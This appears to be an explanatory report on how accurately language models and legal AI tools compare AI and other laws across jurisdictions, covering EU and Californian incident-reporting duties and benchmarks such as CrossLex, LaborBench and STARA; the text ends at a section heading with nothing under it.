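# How reliable AI systems are at comparing countries' AI laws for policymakers

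## What it takes to compare AI laws across countries

Comparative legal research examines how different legal systems handle the same problem. Legislators and officials use it when drafting rules for artificial intelligence (AI), because other jurisdictions may already have tried what they are considering. A jurisdiction is a territory or body with its own law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union (EU). Parliamentary librarians, ministry lawyers and outside law firms have traditionally done this research. Some policymakers now ask a language model instead, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produces similar-looking work in under a minute. Measuring how often those answers are right requires different evidence from finding out whether a wrong answer has ever influenced a policy or statute.

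A legislator might ask which countries require developers to report serious AI incidents. Answering requires six facts about each country listed: which instrument contains the rule, the instrument's legal force, its legal status on the date of the question, who has the duty to report, what triggers that duty, and the penalty for not reporting. An instrument is any document by which a public body sets or proposes rules or policy, from a statute to a strategy paper.

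### The facts behind one entry

The EU is harder to compare than it looks because its general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, contains two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 73, requires providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include certain biometric systems and AI built into regulated products. Providers must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

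The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers a different group, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the market. According to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. The quoted text doesn't give a number of days.

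The Act defines serious incidents as those involving death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Penalties also differ between the two duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For other infringements, the Act requires member states to set their own penalty rules, so a complete answer on high-risk systems could require checking 27 national laws.

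The United States is harder still to compare with other countries because the relevant law comes from its states. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, as Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains. The threshold for reporting is much higher than the EU's. It covers harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, along with narrower cases such as injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws that cover incident reporting, according to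 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The United States does not belong on the legislator's list if the list covers only national duties. In that case, a good answer would leave it off but explain that three state laws apply to some of the world's largest AI developers, which a list of countries alone would not show.

### Legal force and legal status

Binding law differs from voluntary frameworks in legal force. Binding law, or hard law, is a set of rules that a court or authority can enforce. A voluntary framework, or soft law, consists of principles, guidelines or codes that no one is legally obliged to follow. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it ends with the standard declaration that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

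Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores its advice breaks no law. The 2024 edition for generative AI, from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, lists incident reporting as one of nine areas that developers should attend to. A comparison of AI laws should therefore count Singapore among the governments that recommend incident reporting, not among those that require it.

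The distinction affects a large part of the map. Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, compared 14 jurisdictions and found four that rely solely on voluntary schemes, Singapore among them. Five others apply binding AI rules through amendments to existing laws or through secondary legislation, with China the most extensive case. Four have "adopted or proposed" comprehensive AI legislation, and the firm treats the United States separately. The phrase "adopted or proposed" puts enacted law and bills in one group, which is reasonable in a summary of trends but no help to someone who needs to know what companies must do today. (Some instruments are hard to place even on the line between binding and voluntary.)

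An instrument's legal status is whether it is currently proposed, enacted, in application, repealed or lapsed. California has examples of several. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, records in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that SB 53 was proposed on January 7, 2025 and enacted on September 29. The law took effect on a third date. A stricter predecessor, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but was vetoed. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on several further measures, including expanded incident reporting, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists separately from current law. A model that reads about all three could easily describe the vetoed bill or the recommendations as binding on developers.

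The AI Act adds a further complication, because an EU law can be in force for years before its duties apply. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the schedule through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* incorporates the changes:

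| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy provisions and the first prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
| December 2, 2026 | Prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking synthetic content |
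| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses (Annex III) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

Only the two high-risk dates moved. Under the original schedule, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. According to the amending regulation, the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly.

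The duty on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission has explained that its powers to enforce it, including fines, began only a year later. The correct answer to the legislator in March 2026 was therefore that the duty existed but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. The postponement does not mention Article 73, so on paper that article's reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2026. But the postponement does cover the provisions that classify a system as high-risk, so there seem to be no systems the reporting duty can apply to before December 2027. This is an inference from reading the texts together, though it fits the Commission's timeline, which does not list high-risk systems among the things authorities can enforce from August 2026.

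### Why the documents resist comparison

Even if a researcher has found every instrument and dated it correctly, the comparison can still fail because legal texts use similar words for different things. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) gave the lack of shared descriptive concepts as a reason for building the archive. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Alanoca and colleagues, 2025) took up the same problem, with the term "AI regulation" itself as its first example. The British government used the term for a "pro-innovation approach" with no legally binding requirements, while the EU uses it for a law with heavy fines.

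Their remedy is a taxonomy for assessing every text on the same eleven metrics: adoption status, novelty, the maturity of the surrounding digital law, reach (industry, government or individuals), enforcement, sanctions, operationalization, international cooperation, stakeholder consultation, regulatory approach (before or after harm occurs) and regulatory focus (the technology or its uses). The researchers kept only metrics that they could assess without much discretion, read and coded five texts by hand, and interviewed regulators and independent experts. They warn that some of the information, such as enforcement budgets, is not in the legislation.

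A taxonomy puts texts side by side, but the cells still need reading. One heading under enforcement is "continued reporting", which sounds close to what the legislator wants. The five entries describe four quite different duties:

| Text | What the entry describes | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities | In application by stages |
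| Canada's AI and Data Act | Notifying a minister if a high-impact system causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | Lapsed without passing |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting on models trained with more than a set amount of computation | Revoked in January 2025 |
| China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Submitting a safety assessment before receiving a license | Adopted in July 2023 |
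| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Registering and documenting a preliminary assessment | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; before the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025 |

Only the EU and Canadian texts deal with incidents, and Canada's never became law. Someone who ticked all five jurisdictions in this row would wrongly tell the legislator that all five require incident reporting.

Careful human comparisons also contain the kinds of errors people worry about in AI systems. The EU entry merges the reporting duties under Articles 73 and 55, although they bind different companies and send reports to different authorities. Its entry on fines cites Articles 71 and 72a, which are numbers from drafts of the Act; the general penalty rules are in Article 99 of the adopted text. Parts of the paper were also out of date by the time it appeared because, as it notes, the executive order was no longer in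 force and the Canadian bill had stalled. Any fair test of a language model on this task should allow for the fact that experts make errors too.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. When the model answers from training alone, it looks nothing up and generates text that is likely given its training. For a famous law, the answer is often correct because thousands of documents describe the law in the same way. For an obscure provincial guideline, the training text may contain little, but the model can still write a fluent paragraph. The training text also ends at some date. If it ended in early 2026, it would have repeatedly given August 2, 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk rules and mentioned later dates only as a proposal, because the EU did not adopt the change until July of that year.

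Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system searches a document collection or the web for relevant passages, and the model writes its answer from them. This gives the model access to newer law and the reader sources to check, but the answer then depends on what the search finds. The first recital of the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, describes the old schedule, under which all rules would apply by August 2, 2027. An older version of the European Commission's timeline also gives the superseded dates, under the same title as the current version. A system that retrieved either passage could quote an official source accurately and still give the wrong date. Scoring the answer for "faithfulness", the share of claims that the retrieved passages support, would not detect the error.

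A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The outdated date above counts as one because it is false, even though it has a source. Published studies differ in how broadly they define the term, so their hallucination rates are rarely comparable.

### Scoring a list

When the answer is a list, researchers usually report three numbers. Suppose that eight jurisdictions really do have a given rule. A model names ten, and six of them are correct. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are right, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the right entries that the model found, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1:

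F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A model that correctly names just one of eight jurisdictions has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.56, but F1 is 0.22.

F1 gives wrong and missing entries equal weight, but they may not matter equally to a legislator. An official can look up a wrongly listed jurisdiction before relying on it, but nothing in the list would prompt them to look for a missing one. The score also depends on an answer key, which needs a date and a definition of what counts. Its writers must decide, for example, whether California counts as an entry and whether Article 73 counts as a requirement in December 2026.

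### The errors a comparison can contain

Six kinds of error can make a comparison wrong, and a single sentence can contain more than one.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example for incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The answer relies on a law, case or publication that does not exist (a fabricated citation) | A Singaporean "AI Incident Act" that no one ever drafted |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Real law from one jurisdiction appears as the law of another | California's 24-hour deadline given as US federal law |
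| Wrong legal force | A voluntary framework appears as binding law, or the reverse | Singapore's framework listed among the requirements |
| Outdated status | The answer describes a stage that the instrument has left, or a schedule that has changed | Canada's lapsed bill described as pending |
| Omission | A jurisdiction, instrument or duty that belongs in the answer is missing | Article 73 without Article 55, or California without New York and Illinois |
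| False similarity | The answer treats rules as equivalent although their scope, duties or enforcement differ | China's pre-license assessment counted as incident reporting |

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A search of the official database will usually expose an invented source. A checker can catch wrong legal force or wrong jurisdiction by opening the document and reading who issued it and under what authority. Outdated status is harder to catch because the document is genuine, and the checker has to know that a later one exists. Finding an omission requires an independent list to check against, which is often what the official wanted from the model. False similarity can pass a check of every citation, because each law exists and each summary may be accurate on its own. The checker has to read both laws to find the mistake in the comparison.

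## Tests that ask the same question under several legal systems

A fair test of legal comparison needs questions that make sense in every country it covers. Few countries have statutes that correspond section by section, so comparative lawyers usually start from a practical problem instead, such as a landlord keeping a tenant's deposit. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) explains this approach, which is known as functionalism.

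### How CrossLex works

Yang, Tan and colleagues applied this approach to China, California and Germany in their benchmark *CROSSLEX* (August 2026). They identified 55 legal issues that arise in all three and varied the facts of each in seven ways. They then turned the resulting 385 sets of facts ("fact groups") into 6,149 questions.

For each issue, the researchers recorded the rule in each jurisdiction, the legal sources behind it, and mistakes a model might make, such as giving one country's rule as another's. A language model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, wrote the questions and wrong options from these records. Lists of forbidden terms kept out words that would reveal a jurisdiction. Three other models then answered each question without seeing the answer key. The researchers kept a question only if all three agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked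 the remaining questions.

Their opening example is a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the minor's legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve it afterwards. CrossLex has three tasks, which would use this example roughly as follows:

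| Task | What the model has to do | In the membership example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-jurisdiction question | Choose the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction | Told to apply California law, choose "the minor may cancel" |
| Joint choice | Choose the one option that gives the right conclusions for all three | Choose the option that pairs China with ratification, California with cancellation and Germany with consent or approval |
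| Jurisdiction matching | Take conclusions from a shared list and assign one to each jurisdiction | Build those three pairs itself |

Jurisdiction matching means assigning each legal conclusion to the legal system it belongs to. It is the part of CrossLex closest to a policymaker's comparison, because an error means attributing a conclusion to the wrong jurisdiction. Under the main matching score, an answer is correct only if all three assignments are right.

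Yang and colleagues tested 17 models without giving them examples or legal texts. These are the results for the seven largest, in percent:

| Model | Single-jurisdiction questions | Joint choice | Jurisdiction matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
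| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

The researchers conclude that knowing the rules and keeping track of which country each rule belongs to are separate abilities, and that current models are much weaker at the second. That would be a serious problem for anyone using a model to compare laws. However, the way CrossLex scores citations may be another explanation for some models' scores.

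### Scoring the answer and its sources together

Yang and colleagues asked the models to cite the law behind each conclusion and compared those citations with the sources in the answer key. Suppose the key lists sources a, b and c, and a model cites a and d. One of its two citations is right, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the three sources, so recall is 1/3.

F1 = 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

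The combined score for the question, "Grounded Joint", is this 0.4 if the model's legal conclusion is correct and zero if it is wrong, however good the citations are. The final score is the average over all questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every single-jurisdiction question correctly but had a combined score of 46.1 percent on them. Averaged over the three tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 52.1 percent, and GPT-5.6 scored 38.2 percent. Wrong citations lower F1, but so does leaving out one of several sources or citing a relevant provision that isn't in the key, so Claude's score doesn't mean that half of its citations were wrong. Still, someone checking the cited sources would often find that they were not the ones the reviewers had approved.

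Yang and colleagues gave models a keyword search over the three bodies of law, which improved the choice of answer in some settings but raised the combined score only a little. Further training on CrossLex questions improved small models' citations much more than the search did.

### Confused countries or lost answers

GPT-5.6's errors on the matching task tended to fall on the same questions across jurisdictions. It assigned the right conclusion to China in 47.6 percent of questions, to California in 46.6 percent and to Germany in 50.7 percent. If its errors for the three were independent, it would get all three right in about 11 percent of questions (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507). It got all three right in 43.7 percent, almost as often as it got California right.

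GPT-5.6 therefore tended to get either all three jurisdictions right or all three wrong. It got all three right in 43.7 percent of its answers, and its scores for the individual jurisdictions were 3.9, 2.9 and 7.0 points higher than that. These differences come from partly correct answers, which can make up at most 14 percent of the total, so at least 42 percent of answers had no jurisdiction right.

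Mixing up countries would not usually produce this pattern, because a model that swaps the Chinese and German rules still gets California right. Some clustering of errors is natural, since a difficult set of facts may be difficult under every legal system and one misplaced conclusion can displace another. But Claude Opus 4.8's errors on the same questions clustered much less. If they had been independent, Claude would have scored about 84 percent, but it actually scored 86.9 percent.

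The citations suggest what went wrong. A model that matches conclusions to the wrong countries should still cite some of the right laws. CrossLex's published averages make it possible to work out how well each model cited when its matching was right and when it was wrong:

| Model | Average citation F1 when matching was right | Average citation F1 when matching was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 48% |
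| Qwen3.7-Max | 48% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 5% |

For the first four models, citations were about as good whether the matching was right or wrong. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, citations almost disappeared when it was wrong. The simplest explanation is that many of these responses contained nothing the scoring program could use. For example, they may have stopped before the answer or used a layout the program couldn't read. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

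A lack of legal knowledge does not easily explain two other results. A question entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all gave the same answer, yet their successors had three of the four lowest matching scores in the table. GPT-5.6 also answered all the single-jurisdiction questions about California correctly, but it scored 46.6 percent for California in the matching task, compared with 77.8 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024.

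If the answers with no jurisdiction right were all lost in this way, GPT-5.6 matched all three jurisdictions correctly in at least 76 percent of the remaining answers. This figure is inferred from averages. Checking it would require the prompts and the models' responses, which Yang and colleagues plan to release only once a conference or journal accepts the paper. Until then, 43.7 percent is best read as a score for GPT-5.6 used with one particular answer format.

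The results still suggest a real weakness in Claude, Qwen and GLM. All three did worse at matching than at the joint choice, and Qwen3.7-Max fell from 99.6 percent on the joint choice to 71.8 percent on matching. The three models cited normally when they failed, so their errors look like actual mismatches.

Part of that drop comes from the design of the tasks. In the joint choice, the model has to recognize a finished set of pairs, and knowing one country's law well may be enough to rule out most of the other options. In the matching task, the model must make all three matches itself. Some conclusions are also similar. In the membership example, a guardian's ratification in China is not very different from a representative's later approval in Germany, so swapping them would mislead a reader less than saying that the minor could cancel the contract in both countries.

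### The same problems in Multi-Legal-Bench

Scoring faults have produced misleadingly low results before. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave nine models court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks included identifying the type of court, the form of the document and its subject. An earlier version reported accuracies between 0.3 and 74.8 percent on one Czech task. Its scoring program did not handle accents, so it marked the correct Czech word *usnesení* wrong when the answer key had *usneseni*. After Ovcharov fixed this, the models tested scored between 69.8 and 93.1 percent.

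A model can still lose marks for layout because the program reads only the first line of a response. On the same Czech task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more than one line in 370 of 666 answers.

Ovcharov's main finding is that high scores can also mislead. The correct answers come from the courts' own records, and the decisions often state them. A keyword search distinguished Dutch judgments from advisory opinions with 96 percent accuracy, while always guessing the more common type would have scored 50 percent. When Ovcharov masked the words that gave the answer away, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed. Claude's steady score is still weak evidence of legal understanding, because the documents still named the office that issues every advisory opinion.

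Despite the benchmark's name, none of its tasks requires a comparison. Each question is about one document from one country, and the model is given that document. The benchmark also doesn't test GPT or Gemini models. It is more useful as a warning about how to score such tests than as evidence of how well models compare laws.

### Why the easier scores are probably too high

The near-perfect scores on CrossLex's first two tasks should also be treated with caution, because any question on which the three checking models disagreed was rejected or rewritten before the final test. This removes faulty questions, but also sound ones that are hard for strong models. GPT-5.6's score of 99.6 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often it would answer unfiltered legal questions correctly.

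The models also chose from a list of answers, which policymakers don't provide when they type a question. In late 2024, Curran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the harder task of answering without such a list. They took 100 everyday problems from a legal advice forum and asked each model to answer as if the problem had occurred in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The model had to name a relevant provision and summarize it, and lawyers compared the summary with the actual text.

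Errors appeared in 45 percent of responses for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. Major errors appeared in 24, 37 and 46 percent, respectively. Invented laws were rare, at 0.5 percent. When there was an error, the law was usually real, but the model cited a section that didn't exist or described the provision wrongly.

The Sydney results also varied by statute. Models cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times, each time with some error, while their error rate for the national Fair Work Act was 39 percent. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are less accurate on the law of smaller jurisdictions because less text about it exists online, though they did not test this. If so, a model comparing AI laws could be fairly accurate on the EU and poor on a small country in the same table, and readers could not tell from the writing.

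Most of the models in CrossLex are newer than these, but age alone doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Llama-3.3-70B also dates from 2024 and scored 96.1 percent on CrossLex's single-jurisdiction questions. The answer options and the filtering probably account for much of the difference, though the two studies also cover different places and legal problems. Having models answer CrossLex's questions in free text would show how much the options help.

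### Tests on AI law itself

CrossLex covers contract, consumer protection, criminal, family and labor law. These are established fields, and models have had far more text to learn from about them than about AI law. CrossLex also leaves out much of what makes AI rules hard to compare, such as bills that may never pass and voluntary guidelines. Several studies have tested models on AI law, but none of them asked the models to compare different countries' laws.

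The simplest approach is to give models a professional exam. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, August 2025) tested ten models on four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade association that certifies specialists. One exam covered AI governance, including the EU AI Act, and three covered privacy. The models had no access to reference materials. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1 percent, GPT-5 averaged 91.3 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.2. The researchers estimate that a score of about 83 percent guarantees a pass.

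In the US privacy law exam, the ten models did worst on the laws of individual states, the area most relevant to comparison. Together they answered 68 percent of those 14 questions correctly, and no model got more than 11 right. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but it fits the pattern Curran and colleagues found in Australia.

In their prompt, the researchers told the models to use their knowledge of "U.S. privacy laws" but gave the GDPR, an EU regulation, as the first example. The high scores suggest that this wrong-jurisdiction error did little harm.

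*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can apply a rule, while the exams test whether it knows one. GPT-4.1 mini generated 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Three people with legal training rated from 1 to 5 how likely each system was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. The models received the text of the article and rated the same excerpts.

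The researchers compared each model's ratings with the middle of the three human ratings. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863 and GPT-5 scored 0.849. Gemini was within one point of the middle rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54 percent of excerpts higher than the middle human rating, which should worry a regulator more than random error.

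The human raters did not agree especially well. They scored 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is related to the models' kappa scores but not directly comparable with them. One credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Gemini's result therefore shows that it judged much like a typical member of this group, not that its judgments were correct. The researchers also gave the models the relevant law, so the test left out the first step in comparing laws. An official asking how five countries regulate credit scoring would need the model to find the law in each country and check that it was current.

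In the newest study, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (November 2026), Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold wrote 110 open questions on the EU AI Act, each with up to five points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.5 covered every required point on 89.4 percent of questions when it could retrieve passages from the Act, and on 89.1 percent when it could search the web. The best of five specialist products scored 90.3 percent. A model from early 2025 with built-in search scored 70.9 percent. The consultancy regenold, where all three researchers work, ran and funded the study.

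This is much better than the free-text results from 2024, although the two studies differ in more than the age of the models. The EU AI Act is also an easy case because it is probably the most discussed AI law in the world. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer by checking whether it contained the required points. An answer that covered them all but added a false claim could therefore still get full marks, which matters for legal work.

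Some answers may have been better than their scores. Two questions asked whether AI systems with a limited supporting role, such as removing duplicate records, are high-risk when used for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. The answer key had a plain no for both, and nearly all the tested systems failed, often because they answered "not necessarily". That answer is arguably more accurate, because the exemption for such systems does not apply if they profile people.

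The answer key also describes the law as it stood on May 1, 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. One question asks whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, when most of those rules were due to start. A model that searched the web in August and correctly gave the new dates could have lost marks. Virgolin and colleagues state that the July amendment is out of scope, so the best recent result on AI law does not measure whether models notice that the law has changed.

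### When the question doesn't name a country

All these studies told the model which law to apply or made it obvious, but real questions often do neither. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

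When the instructions called for a single answer, 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts used US law or institutions, and 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. All seven models showed this pattern. Without that instruction, the English responses more often compared several countries or stayed general. Wang and Suresh did not check whether the legal content was correct, but even a correct account of US law is the wrong answer for an official in Kenya or Ireland who wrote in English. Naming the country in the question is an easy precaution.

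An open-ended comparison is harder. The legislator asking about incident reporting needs a list of countries, so can't name them in advance. CrossLex always supplies its three jurisdictions, and none of the tests on AI law requires such a list. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 86.9 percent therefore doesn't measure how many countries the model would leave out.

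## Fifty-state comparisons checked against government lawyers' tables

The closest test to the legislator's question about incident reporting uses American unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Each state has its own unemployment insurance law, and the US Department of Labor regularly publishes tables comparing them. Although the subject isn't AI, the task also covers one area of law in many jurisdictions, and the answers can be checked against a professional comparison.

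In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition of these tables into a benchmark called LaborBench. About half a dozen government lawyers spend roughly six months on each edition, which runs to 200 pages and compares the states on 101 dimensions.

### From tables to questions

One table covers the definition of "employer". Federal law sets a standard based on 20 weeks of employment or $1,500 in wages, and the table lists only the states that depart from it. Alaska is listed because employing someone for any length of time counts there, but Alabama isn't listed. Hariri and Ho turned the table into a yes-or-no question for every state, asking whether it defines "employer" differently from federal law. In the answer key, Alaska is a "yes" and Alabama is a "no". Any state missing from the table is therefore a "no" in the key, even if the lawyers left it out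 by mistake.

Hariri and Ho tested five models from 2024 on the yes-or-no questions: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. They combined the models with four search methods, each supplying up to five sections of state unemployment law. Three of the models also answered without search.

The average F1 score was 0.48 without search and 0.67 with it. The best combination, DeepSeek V3 with a Google search model, scored 0.69. It found 86 percent of the provisions in the Department's tables, but 42 percent of its "yes" answers were wrong according to the key.

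These scores are less impressive than they look. The published figures imply that a little over 40 percent of the correct answers are "yes", so a program that always said yes would have an F1 of about 0.6. A program that always said no would be right nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the models without search.

The systems also made mistakes after finding the relevant law. In a sample of 30 answers that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the search returned the relevant provision 93 percent of the time, but the model cited the right one only 73 percent of the time. About a fifth of the answers with the right citation were still wrong. In one case, Gemini correctly read a Colorado rule as requiring work on 20 days, each in a different week, but read nearly identical federal wording as requiring 20 weeks. This made two matching rules appear to differ.

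### How STARA reads a legal code

Ho's lab at Stanford, RegLab, has also built a system specifically for surveys of this kind, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). An ordinary search passes a handful of passages to the model, whereas STARA has the model judge every passage that might be relevant. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe the main steps:

1. The system splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words.
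2. It adds text from elsewhere in the code that a reader would need, such as headings, definitions and the opening words of a list.
3. A keyword filter removes passages that look irrelevant. Users can turn this off, at a higher cost.
4. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B in the 2025 version, applies the user's criteria to each remaining passage and gives its reasons.

The second step matters because a numbered item in a statute is often only part of a sentence. Surani and colleagues measured its effect by asking for every federal crime in the US Code, using the same model throughout. With the bare text, 58 percent of the provisions the system returned defined crimes. Better instructions raised this to 76 percent, and adding each list's opening and closing words to its items raised it to 96 percent.

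On this task, STARA found 99.8 percent of the 1,469 criminal provisions on an existing list. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14 percent, Westlaw's survey tool 7 percent and OpenAI's Deep Research 4 percent, each in its best of three runs. Westlaw's tool also returned 121 provisions that don't exist. The two Deep Research products write reports from a limited number of web sources, so they are poorly suited to finding well over a thousand provisions. They might do much better at listing the countries that require incident reporting.

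### STARA and the commercial tools on LaborBench

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and the AI survey tools sold by Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Ho co-wrote all three papers, so STARA's own lab ran the comparison.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariri and Ho's models with search (average) | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
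| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The first row's figures match the average in Hariri and Ho's paper, although Afane and colleagues describe them as the best of the earlier results. Against the true best F1 of 0.69, STARA's lead before correction is still large, at 12 points instead of the 14 they report.

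Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, and the LexisNexis tool answered yes too rarely. Westlaw's tool was about as accurate as a program that always answers no. However, it accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. For a question on farm workers, they gave the other two systems more than 1,500 characters explaining what counted as a difference from federal law. Westlaw's score therefore partly reflects the character limit, though paying customers face the same limit. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis discloses its search methods.

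The LexisNexis tool's answers also depended on how many states it covered at once. On 24 questions, half of the answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all the states together, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent. The sample is small, but asking about a few jurisdictions at a time is an easy precaution.

STARA is slower, taking about 17 hours to answer five questions across 50 states if the tasks run one after another, or about a quarter of that if four run at once.

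### One question, from statute to table cell

People sometimes receive more in food stamps than they were entitled to. One LaborBench question asks whether a state has the legal authority to recover that debt by deducting it from unemployment benefits. Four states show how an answer gets its score:

| State | What the statute allows | Department's table | STARA | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
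| Alabama | Deducting food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits | Yes | Yes | Both right |
| Alaska | No such deduction | No | No | Both right |
| West Virginia | Deducting food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits | No | Yes | Table wrong |
| Michigan | Sharing information with the federal food-stamp authorities | No | Yes | STARA wrong |

West Virginia's code (§ 21A-6-17) lets the state's commissioner withhold unemployment benefits to recover these debts. The Department's table left the state out, so the answer key had "no" for West Virginia and STARA's correct answer counted as a mistake. The researchers found the omission by opening the section STARA had cited.

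For Michigan, STARA cited a real section on the right subject, but that section authorizes sharing information, not deducting money. Westlaw's tool made the same kind of mistake for Alaska, where it answered yes and cited four provisions that don't authorize the deduction. They cover child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and collection within the food-stamp program. Someone who checked only that the citations existed would have accepted the answer.

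### Errors by the system and by the lawyers

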